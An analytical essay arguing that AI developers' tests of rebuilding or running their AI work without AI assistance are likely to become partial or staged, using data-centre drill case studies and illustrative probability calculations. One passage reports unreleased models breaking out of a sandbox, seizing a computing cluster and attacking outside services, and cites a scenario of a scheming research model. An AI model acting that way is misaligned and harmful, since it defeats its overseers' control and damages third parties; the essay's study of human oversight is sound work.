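# Why AI developers' tests of rebuilding AI without AI help may become staged and partial

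## What a reconstitution test is and why a developer would run one

In a reconstitution test, an AI company's staff try to rebuild or run their AI development, or a stated part of it, without AI assistance. The idea mainly concerns frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, because they now use their own models to build the next ones. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*). A company that relies on AI this much may not know what its engineers could still do without it.

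As of early October 2026, no frontier developer appears to have published such a test or a promise to hold one. Predictions about how the tests would turn out therefore rest on indirect evidence from drills in other fields, how developers treat the tests they already run, and studies of people working without AI. Here the prediction is that if developers adopt reconstitution tests, they will over time leave out the hardest parts or arrange the tests so that staff pass.

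### The rebuild claim and the run claim

A developer that says its people could manage without AI can mean two different things. One is the rebuild claim, that staff could recreate a model and the systems that train it. Suppose the developer had to discard its current model and all the software that model wrote. For the rebuild claim to be true, its engineers would have to be able to start from raw data and an empty code repository, write the programs that clean the data and spread the training over thousands of chips, and produce a model of a stated quality by a stated date.

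The run claim is that staff could keep the existing training, evaluation and serving systems working. For example, if a group of machines failed at night during a training run, the engineers on call would have to find the fault, restart the run from the last saved copy and keep the public service up without an AI assistant to read the error logs.

Evidence for one claim is weak evidence for the other. Engineers who can restart a training run may not be able to write the software behind it, even if they have restarted it many times. And a team that could write its own simpler system in a year might not be able to find a bug overnight in a large system that AI agents wrote and nobody has read closely.

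A well-kept archive also does not prove that a developer could rebuild its AI without AI help. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) treats a repository that contains an answer as a resource, and adds that a group understands the matter only if usable connections exist between that resource and what its people can do. No experiment supports this conceptual point, but it fits the case well. For example, a runbook, the written procedure for handling a known fault, helps an engineer who can tell when she is facing a different fault.

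### How a developer makes a model

Staff first collect text, computer code, images and other material, remove duplicates and junk, and decide how much of each kind to use. In pretraining, a program adjusts the billions of numbers that make up the model so that it predicts the next fragment of text in the data more accurately. This uses thousands of chips, usually for weeks or months. In reinforcement learning, which comes next, the model attempts tasks inside software called an environment, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. In evaluation, staff measure what the model can do and whether it behaves safely. Serving means running the finished model on the developer's computers for customers and staff. In practice the stages overlap, and staff go back to the data after a bad evaluation.

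*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, divides the human work between research scientists and research engineers. Scientists form hypotheses, design experiments, interpret unexpected results and decide which ideas get computing time. Engineers write the code for experiments, monitor runs for crashes, fix bugs, and build datasets and environments. At the time of the workshop, AI seemed most useful for engineering. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, has since reported signs that AI is quickly getting better at choosing which experiments to try, though it considers the evidence there less clear. The division matters for testing because every developer will have a hard component, the part of AI development that its staff are least likely to manage without AI, and that part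 may change between model generations.

Engineers use AI as a tool in this work, to help write code or trace faults, but AI output can also become an ingredient of the new model, and that dependence is easy to overlook. Toner and colleagues describe developers using language models as judges "at massive scale" to filter training data, carry out safety training and grade solutions to problems. One employee of a frontier company told the workshop that he was using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand reinforcement learning environments, far more than he could have made himself. If he had stopped using those tools for a week, the environments he had already generated would still have been in the training recipe.

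### The withdrawal boundary

Every reconstitution test therefore needs a withdrawal boundary, which is a rule for which AI systems and earlier AI outputs are unavailable during the test. Four levels cover most of the choices, and each level also removes everything that the levels below it remove.

| Level | What staff lose | What staff keep |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No newest model | The developer's latest model, in every form | Older models, including agents that run on them |
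| 2. No AI agents | Any AI system that carries out multi-step work by itself | Chat assistants and code completion from older models |
| 3. No AI assistance to staff | Chat, code completion and every other AI aid | Ordinary software, and any models that work inside the recipe |
| 4. No AI inside the recipe | Synthetic data (training material that a model generated), AI filters and AI graders | Data from people, human judges, and fixed programs that check answers |

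The same test result can show different things at different levels of the table. For example, scores in a reinforcement learning run might collapse during a test, and a team might find the cause and restart the run within two days. If the developer withdrew only its newest model, an agent running on last year's model may have done most of the searching, so the pass shows that the company can manage without its newest model but little about what its staff can do. If it also withdrew agents, somebody had to plan the search, although a chat assistant could still explain each unfamiliar file. If staff had no AI assistance, the engineers read and repaired the training code themselves, which is what most readers would assume the result meant. Yet the repaired run may still get its scores from an AI grader. Only at level 4 would the team have had to replace that grader with human judges or a checking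 program, and so find out whether training can continue without another model's judgement.

All four results could be reported under the headline "staff restored a failed training run", so a reader who is not also told the test's boundary cannot tell which result it describes.

At Level 4, if the current recipe depends on synthetic data and AI graders, a team that gives them up is following a different recipe and may well get a weaker model. A rebuild claim therefore has to state how good the resulting model must be, or any trained network would count as a success.

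A test also needs a rule about which earlier AI outputs engineers may use. A test of the run claim can reasonably leave AI-written code in place, since the claim is about keeping that code working. Letting engineers copy the old training code would defeat the purpose of testing the rebuild claim, because it would show only that they can install it. It is less clear whether to allow AI-written documentation. A developer that lost access to its models would still have the documents, but one that had come to distrust the model that wrote them could not safely follow them.

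Developers may come to work routinely under some versions of the boundary. Bodkin and colleagues cite a proposal to require developers to wait before using a new model for AI research. During the wait, a developer would work at close to level 1.

### Reasons to want the ability

The most serious reason to run a reconstitution test is that a developer may come to suspect its own model. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on how companies deploy AI internally, examines the possibility that a developer unknowingly automates its research with a scheming system, one that covertly and strategically pursues goals its makers did not intend. The primer presents this as a scenario and records no actual case. But in July 2026, IFP recounts, several instances of unreleased OpenAI models broke out of an internal sandbox, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services,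 including the model-hosting company Hugging Face. After such an event, a developer has to inspect logs, code and perhaps training runs that the suspect model could have touched. The Hugging Face case produced so much evidence that investigators had to "heavily delegate" their analysis, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). When analysis is delegated to another model, the findings are only as reliable as that model, so someone has to be able to check at least a sample of them by hand.

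Outages are a more ordinary reason to run a test. A developer's internal assistant runs on serving systems that sometimes fail. If the same failure takes down both the public service and the assistant, the engineers lose their main diagnostic aid when they need it and must start the repair without it. This is a reason to test the run claim over hours or days, but not to rebuild anything.

A pause in automated research would last longer. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to help develop the means to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. IFP interprets pacing as shifting computing power and talent away from the riskiest automated research once it crosses a threshold, and toward wider use of existing AI or work that makes further automation safer. How much unaided skill a pause would require depends on its terms.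 Under IFP's version, AI progress might still be much faster than today, and staff would presumably keep most of their tools. A stricter pause that barred AI from all AI research would also stop safety work unless people could do it themselves. A developer whose staff cannot work without AI has a strong reason to resist such a pause or end it early.

The remaining reason is oversight. Toner and colleagues expect human oversight of AI research to decline as automation grows, because the process would produce fewer outputs that people can read and leave less time to review them, while competition pushes companies to move fast. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that automation leaves people least prepared for the rare events in which oversight matters most. Someone who has recently done the work without AI should be more likely to notice when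 an AI system has done it badly. How much more likely is uncertain, and a supervisor may not need to be able to do the whole job. Oversight is the weakest of the four reasons for a full rebuild test, because shorter checks might serve it nearly as well.

### Whether some AI will always be available

A sceptic can object that staff will never face a total loss of AI. Developers keep their older models, rivals sell access to theirs, and anyone can download open-weight models, whose makers publish the trained parameters. Toner and colleagues note that some observers see AI tools in research as an ordinary advance, like the move from machine code to modern programming languages. On that view, testing staff without AI is like testing them without compilers, which nobody does.

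The objection is strong for outages, because a contract with a rival or an older model on separate machines would cover many of them. A developer that prepares only for outages could reasonably stop at level 1 or 2. The objection is weaker when the developer suspects a model. An older model from the same company may share data, graders or training code with the suspect model, and in some cases helped build it. Using a rival's model exposes the company's most sensitive code to a competitor. Running an open-weight model on the developer's own machines avoids that exposure, but the model may be too weak for the task, and another company trained it by methods the developer cannot fully inspect. A general pause on using AI in AI research would rule out rival and open models too. No substitute model helps with oversight, because the aim there is for people to understand the work.

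The comparison with compilers is also limited, because engineers increasingly ask AI models which experiment to run next or whether a result is sound, and they do not ask a compiler such questions. The more of that judgement they hand over, the less losing AI help resembles losing a compiler. Still, the objection is right that level 3 and level 4 prepare for unlikely situations, and a developer has to weigh them against cheaper precautions.

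### What exists so far

Frontier developers already promise a good deal of testing, nearly all of it on models. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, covers the published policies of twelve companies. Those policies set capability thresholds, for example for automated AI research, and commit the companies to evaluate whether their models are approaching them. Such an evaluation measures how much of the research a model could do, but not how much the staff could still do themselves. The two can change independently, since a model may become able to write training code whether or not the engineers have stayed in practice at writing it.

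An overview of common elements could miss an unusual commitment in a single policy. Bodkin and colleagues looked more directly and know of no published assurance regime for frontier AI that makes continued development conditional on evidence that the responsible people understand what they are building. They observe that OpenAI and Anthropic publish measures of automation, including how often people correct AI agents, but that none of these shows how well staff understand the systems. The frequency of corrections doesn't distinguish an engineer who saw the error in the code from one who only noticed that the output looked wrong. Both companies also hold certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI, but its auditors check whether management processes exist, not whether staff have this understanding.

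The closest proposals concern understanding. One, made in 2025, is that developers should understand the safety-critical details of automated AI development. A company could partly meet this demand with documents and briefings, without anyone having to do the work. Bodkin and colleagues go further by proposing comprehension audits, in which outside auditors question staff about their recent work.

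Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, come closest to the idea of taking AI away, although they write about AI users in general and not about frontier developers. They define a Cognitive Integrity Threshold, the least understanding a person in a given role must keep for their oversight to be meaningful. The person must be able to find errors in an output that reads well, reconstruct the reasoning behind it under time pressure, and recognise when the task should stop or go to someone else. Strength in one of these abilities does not make up for failure in another. In their account, people below the threshold go on approving the work but can no longer govern it, and the loss may stay hidden until something unusual happens, because the AI compensates for it on normal days.

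Lin and colleagues propose periodic "tool-independent drills" to find out how much people depend on AI by having them work without it. An examiner could ask software engineers to diagnose a planted bug or trace the causes of a past incident. If people turn out to depend fully on the AI's reasoning, the institution must change how they work with it or admit that its human reviewer is a placeholder.

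Such a drill is a short level 3 test on a narrow task, and its bar is deliberately set well below the rebuild claim. Lin and colleagues say their threshold does not require full manual skill, so a developer need not remember a programming language's syntax and a doctor need not diagnose without AI. An engineer could pass by explaining why a training system fails and still be unable to write a new one. Their position paper offers no measured value for the threshold and no trial of the drills, so it does not show how staff at an AI company would do.

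Lin and colleagues warn that designs like their own can turn into box-ticking. When an everyday prompt asks people to think before accepting an AI's answer, some type a stock reply to satisfy it, and others skip the check because their managers reward speed and volume. Lin and colleagues consider this a rational response to incentives, not a personal failing. Their list covers small checks within daily work, so applying it to an occasional company-wide test goes beyond what they describe, but managers who want a model shipped on time face a similar conflict between speed and careful checking on a larger scale.

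### Full, partial, staged and skipped tests

Whether a test is adequate depends on what the developer claims it shows. A full test exercises every component the claim covers, under realistic conditions, while a partial test leaves some out. For example, a test in which engineers rebuild the data-cleaning software by hand is full if the company claims only that it can rebuild that software, but partial if the company also claims that it could rebuild its models.

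In a staged test, someone has arranged the date, staff, tasks or answers in advance so that a pass is likely. A company might choose its most experienced engineers, tell them a month ahead which system will fail, and let them practise the repair. Preparation makes a test staged when it settles beforehand what the test was supposed to find out. Advance notice alone does not make a test staged, since nobody should break a live training run without preparation. A skipped test is one that the developer scheduled and then cancelled, put off indefinitely or replaced with a paper review.

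Drift occurs when successive tests become partial or staged, or are skipped, while the developer's claim stays the same. It produces false assurance, meaning that a passed test gives more confidence than what was tested justifies. A developer can also give false assurance without drift if it stages its first test and repeats it unchanged.

The prediction is that, among frontier developers that schedule at least three reconstitution tests of the same claim, most will by the third have dropped a hard component, moved to a weaker withdrawal level, arranged more of the test in advance, or skipped a test, and will still be making the original claim. The prediction is false if most of these developers keep their tests as demanding as the first or make them harder, or if they cut the tests but narrow their public claims to match. If the dropped components are mostly ones that staff handle easily,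 the tests have drifted, but the idea that developers avoid the hardest parts is wrong. If no developer schedules three tests, the prediction remains untested.

Checking any of this would require a record of each test that covers the claim, the components, the withdrawal level, the notice staff received, and who chose the tasks and graded the result. A developer could publish that record itself. An embedded evaluator (an outside assessor who works inside the company with access close to an employee's) could also keep it, and would be better placed to note which components the company considered but left out.

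## How a passed drill can mislead

The claim "our staff could keep training running without AI" means that staff could load the data, start the run, replace failed machines, work out why scores had collapsed, and judge whether the resulting model was good enough to release. If they would fail at any one of these tasks, the claim is false.

Suppose a developer tests this claim with two days and a limited number of chips. The planners choose loading data, starting a run and replacing a failed machine, because those tasks fit the time. They leave out diagnosing the collapsed scores because nobody knows how long that would take. The team passes. The engineers know what they did, but their report to the executives opens with "training team passed its no-AI test", and by the time the result reaches the board it is one line in a table. Nobody has lied, but a director who sees only that line will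 become more confident in everything the test's name suggests, including the diagnosis, which was not tested.

That confidence can weaken skills the drill doesn't test. An executive who believes that people could take over has less reason to keep engineers practising diagnosis. AI agents then do more of it and the engineers get worse at it, but the next test would still go well because it covers the same three tasks.

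### Facebook's outage of 4 October 2021

No published AI drill shows this happening. But data-centre operators have run comparable drills for years, and a few, including Facebook (now Meta), have described what the drills missed.

In October 2012 Hurricane Sandy came within 30 miles of one of Facebook's main sites, when the company had only three major data centres. *The Evolution of Disaster Recovery at Meta* (Meta, 2023) traces the company's disaster programme to that near miss. By 2014 a team called Project Storm was rehearsing the loss of a data centre, according to AIwire's *Facebook and Natural Disasters* (2016). The first attempts went badly, and engineers found it much harder to restore a site than to shut it down. They continued the drills, timing and grading themselves.

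*Maelstrom*, a 2018 paper by Veeraraghavan, Meza and colleagues at Facebook, describes quarterly "storm" tests in which staff moved all traffic out of one data centre, stopped copying data to and from it, and isolated it from the network. They did this to verify that every Facebook product would still work after the total loss of that data centre. The paper states that the method assumes a disaster affects only a fraction of the company's infrastructure. This is reasonable for hurricanes and earthquakes, which are local, and the company guarded against software mistakes by releasing changes in one place at a time.

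That assumption did not hold for the backbone, the private network of tens of thousands of miles of fibre-optic cable that links all the company's data centres. Staff could cope with partial damage. When cut cables removed more than 85% of the capacity connecting one data centre, operators moved its traffic elsewhere in about an hour and a half. But if every data centre loses its connection at once, there is nowhere to move the traffic.

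On 4 October 2021, a command sent during routine maintenance to assess the available capacity of Facebook's backbone network instead took down all of its connections (Facebook, 2021, *More details about the Oct. 4 Facebook outage*). A tool that audits such commands should have blocked it but failed because of a bug. The data centres lost contact with one another and with the internet.

A sensible safety rule then caused a second failure. Facebook's smaller facilities run DNS servers, which translate web names into the numerical addresses of servers. If a DNS server cannot reach the data centres, it stops advertising its own address to the rest of the internet, because its connection is probably faulty. When a storm isolates one region (a group of neighbouring data centres), the DNS servers should still be able to reach the other regions and keep advertising. But when the whole backbone went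 down, they all stopped advertising at once, and nobody outside could find them even though they were still running.

The same failures disabled the access and tools that engineers needed for repairs. Both their normal remote access and the separate emergency access were down, and many of their diagnostic tools needed DNS. *Building Resilient Monitoring at Meta* (Meta, 2023) reports that responders could not open any internal system, including monitoring. The company had to send people to the data centres, where strict physical security delayed them and the routers were hard to modify even with physical access. The outage lasted about six hours, according to *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously* (Richard, 2022).

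The storms had taken services, data centres and entire regions offline. But Facebook acknowledges in its account that it had "never previously run a storm that simulated our global backbone being taken offline", and the backbone was the component that failed. The storms tested most of the claim that the company could survive losing one region, but only part of the broader claim that it could recover from any major failure.

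Even the regional drills covered less than public descriptions of them might suggest. Meta says that before 2022 it had only disconnected regions and had never shut down a working one, so it did not know how recovery from a power loss would go. But AIwire reported that the team decided to "pull the plug and see what happened", and Facebook wrote of taking an "entire region offline". Meta began powering regions down and up again only when trouble on the European electricity grid threatened one of its sites. In the first version of that test, the program managing the shutdown responded to its own shutdown signal and stopped before it had stopped everything else.

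The account of the outage is the company's own, and when Communications of the ACM asked about the faulty audit tool, a spokesman had nothing to add, so outsiders do not know the exact command or bug. The 2018 paper stated its assumption, so anyone who had read it closely would not have been misled. An outage chosen because the drills missed its cause also cannot show how often drills mislead. Veeraraghavan and colleagues credit the system they tested in their drills with helping to deal with more than 100 outages. Still, the case establishes that years of regular drills can leave untested a failure that disables everything at once, including the repair tools.

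Meta's drills have since become harder, which also counts against the prediction of drift. After the first power-down tests, Meta disconnected two regions at once. Its *Lights Out, Systems On* (2026) describes cutting power to large working regions while trying to avoid any preparation. The company adds that earlier storm drills mostly checked storage and databases, and that it is still working towards such tests with live user traffic.

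### Leaving out a part by accident

Facebook's engineers knew about their backbone, but planners can also leave out a component because they don't know that their claim depends on it. Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for other companies' websites, ran its customer dashboard and related services from three data centres in Oregon that were supposed to back one another up. Its chief executive, Prince (2023), writes in *Post mortem on the Cloudflare Control Plane and Analytics Outage* that staff had taken two of the sites offline, separately and together. At the third, they had switched off only the machines in the shared backup system, never the whole building.

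When a data center that Cloudflare used lost power on 2 November 2023, some services that the company thought it had protected failed too. These services ran on a backup system but depended on two log-processing programs that ran only in that data center. An AI developer could make the same mistake if a restart script called a language model to interpret an error message and nobody on the team remembered that it did.

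Cloudflare then spent months redesigning the system and in February 2024 tested it by deliberately cutting off a data centre. On 26 March the same site lost power again. This time customers could use the dashboard after seven minutes, compared with at least six hours in November (Prince, Graham-Cumming and Hartman, 2024, *Major data center power failure (again)*). Restarting the site took about 10 hours instead of 72. Most of the improvement came from the redesign, but the February test had also exposed a flaw in log delivery while a backup in Amsterdam could cover for it, and had shown staff how their systems should react. Staff also expected the analytics service to fail, because they had not finished moving it, and it did.

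### Ten components

A calculation shows how much an omission can matter. The numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for an AI developer. Suppose a rebuild claim covers ten components, and success on each is independent of success on the others. Staff have a 98% chance of rebuilding each of eight components and a 40% chance of rebuilding each of the two hard ones.

Chance of passing a drill of the eight easier components: 0.98⁸ ≈ 0.85

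Chance of rebuilding all ten: 0.98⁸ × 0.4² ≈ 0.85 × 0.16 ≈ 0.14

Staff would therefore pass the drill about 85% of the time, but could do the whole job only about 14% of the time. A pass raises the chance that they can do the whole job only to 16% (0.4²), because they must still rebuild the two harder components. Someone who took the pass as proof of the rebuild claim would be wrong about five times in six.

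Coverage percentages are misleading for the same reason. "We tested eight of our ten components" sounds like 80% of the job, but most of the risk lies in the two hard components the drill left out. If training and practice made staff certain to succeed at all eight tested components, the chance of rebuilding everything would rise only from 14% to 16%. If they became certain to succeed at just one of the hard components instead, it would rise to 34%.

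A planner has an obvious reason to leave the two hard components out of the drill. Adding one would cut the chance of a pass from 85% to 34%, and adding both would cut it to 14%, even though the staff would be just as capable.

### How far a pass should change a reader's mind

The calculation above took the staff's abilities as known. In reality the reader doesn't know them, and the test is supposed to help. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives the size of the revision:

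odds after a pass = odds before × (chance that capable staff pass ÷ chance that incapable staff pass)

"Capable" here means able to handle the hard parts. Suppose a reader starts at even odds, thinking it 50% likely that the staff are capable. If the drill omits the hard parts, and skill at those parts is unrelated to skill at the easier ones, capable and incapable staff are equally likely to pass. The likelihood ratio is then 1, and a pass does not change the odds. Ten such passes in a row would not change the odds either, even though they would look impressive in an annual report.

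Now suppose the drill includes the hard parts, which capable staff pass with probability 0.9 and incapable staff with probability 0.1. A pass is nine times as likely if the staff are capable, so it raises the reader's belief that they are capable from 50% to 90%. A failure lowers it from 50% to 10%.

The table adds two other drills for comparison. All its figures are illustrative, and the reader always starts at 50%.

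| Drill | Capable staff pass | Incapable staff pass | Belief after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omits the hard parts | 85% | 85% | 50% |
| Omits the hard parts, but the same skills help with easy and hard parts | 95% | 75% | 56% |
| Includes the hard parts, but staff get most of the answers beforehand | 90% | 80% | 53% |
| Includes the hard parts under realistic conditions | 90% | 10% | 90% |

The figure to ask about is in the third column. A pass is informative only if staff who lacked the ability would probably have failed, and if a developer publishes only passes, outsiders cannot estimate how likely that was. The drill with the leaked answers shows that a pass can be uninformative even when the drill nominally includes a hard component.

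Reports of failure need some detail too. If a drill covered all ten components and the developer reported only that staff had failed, the reader's belief should fall to about 20%, not 10%, because a mistake on one of the easier components could have caused the failure. A result for each component would show where staff had failed.

### When failures share a cause

Both examples treat the components as separate. In a real company they are unlikely to be, because the same engineers work on several components and the same AI tools support all of them.

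Shared skill makes a partial drill somewhat more informative. If people who are good at cleaning data by hand also tend to be good at diagnosing a failed run, passing the first task is mild evidence that they can do the second. In the table, this raises belief from 50% to 56%. Shared skill also improves the odds of completing the whole job. If staff in the ten-component example always succeeded or failed at the two hard components together, their chance of rebuilding everything would be 34% instead of 14%.

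This effect has a limit, though. Suppose success on all ten components were linked as tightly as the individual probabilities allow, so that anyone who could manage a hard component could certainly manage the easy ones. Staff would then pass the eight-component drill 98% of the time and rebuild all ten 40% of the time. A pass would raise the chance of rebuilding all ten only from 40% to 41%. When nearly everyone passes a drill, a pass gives little information about other skills, however closely related they are.

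Shared support has the opposite effect, as Facebook discovered. Suppose the 0.98 chance of success for each of the eight easier components depended on a common tool, such as an AI system that searches the logs. Without the tool, the chance might be 0.8 for each. The chance of succeeding at all eight would then drop from 85% to 17%, even before counting the hard components. A developer that tests its components one at a time, with AI still running everywhere else, could pass all eight tests without discovering this drop.

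People can also be the shared support. Three senior engineers might help every team through its own test at different times during a year. If the developer withdrew AI from every team on the same day, the engineers could not help them all at once.

Meta handles the equivalent problem in its buildings by grouping regions that could fail together. Meta says each of these "correlated fate zones" shares a risk, such as the same storm or power supply, and that its monitoring teams spread their capacity across several zones. An AI developer could similarly list the components that rely on the same model, tool or few people, and then withdraw that support from all of them in one test.

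### What an honest partial test is worth

Partial tests can still be worth running. A test of three components is good evidence about those three, as long as the developer claims no more than that. Power-grid operators also test their restart plans in parts, because they can't reasonably black out a region for practice.

Facebook's outage shows the value of partial tests. When the backbone came back, engineers could not switch everything on at once. Power use at individual data centres had fallen by tens of megawatts, and a sudden return to normal could have endangered anything from electrical systems to caches, the stores of frequently used data. Staff had practised this kind of restart in the storm drills, and the services came back without another systemwide failure. But the monitoring systems worked poorly for several more hours, because thousands of reconnecting systems and tens of thousands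 of worried engineers queried them at once, taking some to four to ten times their usual daily peak. Meta later concluded that it had not prepared them for a surge on that scale.

Small tests are also a practical way to reach larger ones. Facebook's first tests of moving traffic out of a data centre covered only its web servers, took more than 10 hours and were repeatedly interrupted. After a year the company added two more services. By 2018 it could move all user traffic out of any data centre in less than 40 minutes and ran such tests several times a week. If it had waited until it could test everything, it would have learned much less in the meantime.

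A tool called BellJar is a good model for reporting a partial test. As Meta (2022) describes it, engineers place a service in an artificial environment where only the basic operating system works. They list the other systems the service may use, then try to restore it by following its written recovery procedure. A pass means only that this procedure works in any outage that leaves at least the listed systems running. Because the list is part of the test, anyone can check what the result assumes.

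Compiling the list is often useful in itself. Many teams discovered that their services depended on systems they had never thought about. In one case, a routine programming language upgrade had made recovery tools dependent on obscure services.

An AI developer could report a partial reconstitution test in much the same way: "Six engineers restarted a failed training run in nine hours without AI assistance. The AI graders stayed on, and we did not test the data filters. This result supports our run claim for restarts only." That is short enough to copy into a board paper without cuts, and directors can see from it which questions are still open.

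Even honest partial tests can miss faults in the connections between components. *(Almost) Fail & Tell* (Lopreiato, Iyengar and colleagues, 2026) describes a faulty update at Meta that caused the program managing services in one data centre to stop jobs by mistake. One of those jobs was a service that the program itself needed, so engineers could not reverse the update in the usual way. They moved users to other data centres and restarted the program with the BellJar recovery tools, and most users noticed only a short interruption. The tools worked because staff had tested them beforehand, but Meta's systems for tracking dependencies had failed to detect this circular one. The team now holds mandatory recovery drills because engineers need the tools so rarely that they could forget how to use them.

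An AI developer could honestly test all ten components one at a time, and choosing them at random would make it harder to keep postponing the difficult ones. The developer would still need to test them together eventually, because ten separate passes would not reveal a circular dependency or a shortage of experts.

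## Reliance on AI-built tools and the parts staff would leave out

Developers have to choose tasks before they can test any component, and choosing well gets harder as AI takes over more of the work. The tasks engineers least want to do without AI are often the ones where it helps them most, so testing those tasks would show the most about how much the company depends on it. If staff help choose the tasks, they can leave these out without anyone deciding to make the test easier.

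### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude, the company's own model, wrote more than 80% of the lines of code merged into its production code as of May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic calls the 80% figure conservative because its method fails to attribute some of Claude's code and because the remainder includes files that other software generated automatically. Its leaders have estimated 90% or more when they also count scripts and experimental code.

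Google counts the share of its new code that AI generated and engineers then approved. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites an early figure of 50%. According to Bodkin and colleagues, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, gave 75% at the company's Cloud Next conference in 2026, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, put his company's share at 80% in an interview. The companies don't count the same thing, so these percentages can't be used to rank them.

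Anthropic rates AI's role in its research as a whole on a scale devised by Epoch AI, a research organisation. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human involved. At AL4 the AI "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the result. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or higher, with AL3 meaning that AI collaborates under close direction. No area that Anthropic measured had reached AL5. The company worked out these shares from internal records, including Slack messages.

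All these figures, which the companies report about themselves, measure what AI does, not what people could do without it. Two developers could both report 80% even if one still employed the engineers who wrote its training system by hand and most of the other's staff had never worked there without agents.

Even when AI writes a high share of the code, people may write as much as before. Anthropic says that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If a fifth of that code is not attributed to Claude, that fifth is 1.6 times an engineer's daily output in 2024 (8 × 0.2). Some of it is automatically generated, and some is Claude's work that the company failed to attribute, so engineers are probably not writing more code by hand than they used to. But these figures don't show how much practice they still get.

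The volume of code matters more for the run claim, because staff would have to keep all of it working. Anthropic says human review has become a bottleneck as the company produces more code. Chan and colleagues warn that researchers who do less hands-on work could lose the detailed knowledge of systems and codebases that they need to spot errors. They also see reasons for optimism, because AI systems leave extensive logs that people can inspect, and researchers freed from routine coding could spend the time on oversight if their employers let them.

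In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams, and the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview, then its newest model, as they would have without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. If the fourfold estimate were right, staff in a two-day test without AI would get through about half a day's normal work.

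Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, starts instead from the eightfold rise in merged code and concludes that coding agents alone have more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. He assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025. Some of his colleagues disagree, and he notes that Claude checked his mathematics but no second person did.

Both estimates are about speed. An engineer who works four times more slowly without AI can still restart a training run if the claim allows her enough time, but more time would not be enough for an engineer who cannot find the fault at all. An average speed-up does not measure how many engineers are in that second position.

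### What staff say about their own dependence

Some employees have described the change more bluntly. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in 2026 that "I myself barely look at raw code anymore", and that engineers were coming to depend on models even to see what was going on. Another OpenAI researcher, who posts under the name roon, said that he and his colleagues had little choice but to have one copy of the company's Astra model read what another had produced. He thought people had still been reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier. Bodkin and colleagues quote both men, as well as Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code. Cherny wrote in July 2026 that Anthropic was on the third step of his scale of AI adoption, where people intervene only in exceptional cases, and was pushing toward the fourth, where Claude itself starts most of the agents.

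Anthropic quotes an employee who had not written any code for about five months. Another said that on good days everything was automated and nothing they did seemed to matter, but on days when everything broke, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". The second remark is more relevant to a reconstitution test, because a company would need people to take over when everything breaks.

None of this is a fair sample of opinion. Selsam was writing a personal statement on AI risk, and Anthropic chose its employees' remarks for an article about how quickly AI is automating their work. The statements also describe habits rather than abilities. An engineer who has stopped reading code may still be able to read it, and one who has not written any for five months would probably be slow on the first morning. A test could show whether she would still be slow after a week.

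### Where AI is used in each component

Developers need more than code. The table below lists eight components and shows whether AI is mainly a tool that staff use or an ingredient of the model they are making. No frontier developer has published what happens when its staff lose this help, so every entry in the fourth column is an inference. The last column gives the evidence for what AI does.

| Component | What AI does | Tool or ingredient | Why staff would struggle without it | Evidence for AI's role |
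|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering and synthetic data | Judges which material to keep and writes some of it | Ingredient | People cannot read enough text to replace it | Documented by Toner and colleagues for filtering and by Chan and colleagues for synthetic data |
| Low-level chip code | Rewrites programs to run faster on the chips | Tool, but its code stays in the system | Finding each improvement by hand is slow, specialised work | Inferred from Anthropic's test on a small training program |
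| Cluster operation | Searches running jobs for the cause of a crash | Tool | The fault may be one setting among thousands of jobs | Documented in one incident at Anthropic |
| Reinforcement-learning environments | Writes the tasks on which a model trains | Both | A person can write far fewer | Documented by Toner and colleagues from one employee's account |
| AI graders | Score a model's attempts during training | Ingredient | Human judges are slower, and fixed programs can check only some answers | Documented by Toner and colleagues |
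| Evaluation | Judges whether a model did a task well | Tool | Staff would have to read long records, and their scores might not match earlier ones | Documented for coding sessions at Anthropic; inferred for safety tests |
| Monitoring | Screens what agents do and flags suspicious cases | Tool | There are too many records to read | Mint documents automated screening; that AI models do it is inferred |
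| Serving | Finds and repairs faults in the public service | Tool | Engineers must fix code that other people or agents wrote | Documented for one class of errors at Anthropic |

Eight rows are a coarse division of the work. Epoch AI splits AI research and development into more than sixty tasks in six categories and rates how far current AI automates each task on a scale from 0 to 5. It presents the list as a first attempt that may have missed some tasks, but a planner could still use something like it to find omissions that a label such as "serving" would hide. For example, a team might easily restart a server but be unable to fix a particular kind of error.

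The table has no row for deciding what to research, because people still do much of that themselves. Anthropic says large gaps remain in Claude's judgement about which goals to pursue. It also examined 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn. Given only the earlier part of the session, Mythos Preview suggested a better next step 64% of the time, as judged by another copy of Claude that knew how the session ended. In 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions beat the human choice only about 20% of the time. So choosing experiments is probably not yet a hard component, although it could become one.

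#### The ingredients

A company can switch off its coding assistants for a day and observe the effect. Filters and graders are harder to remove, because staff must replace them and then train a model to find out whether the replacements work.

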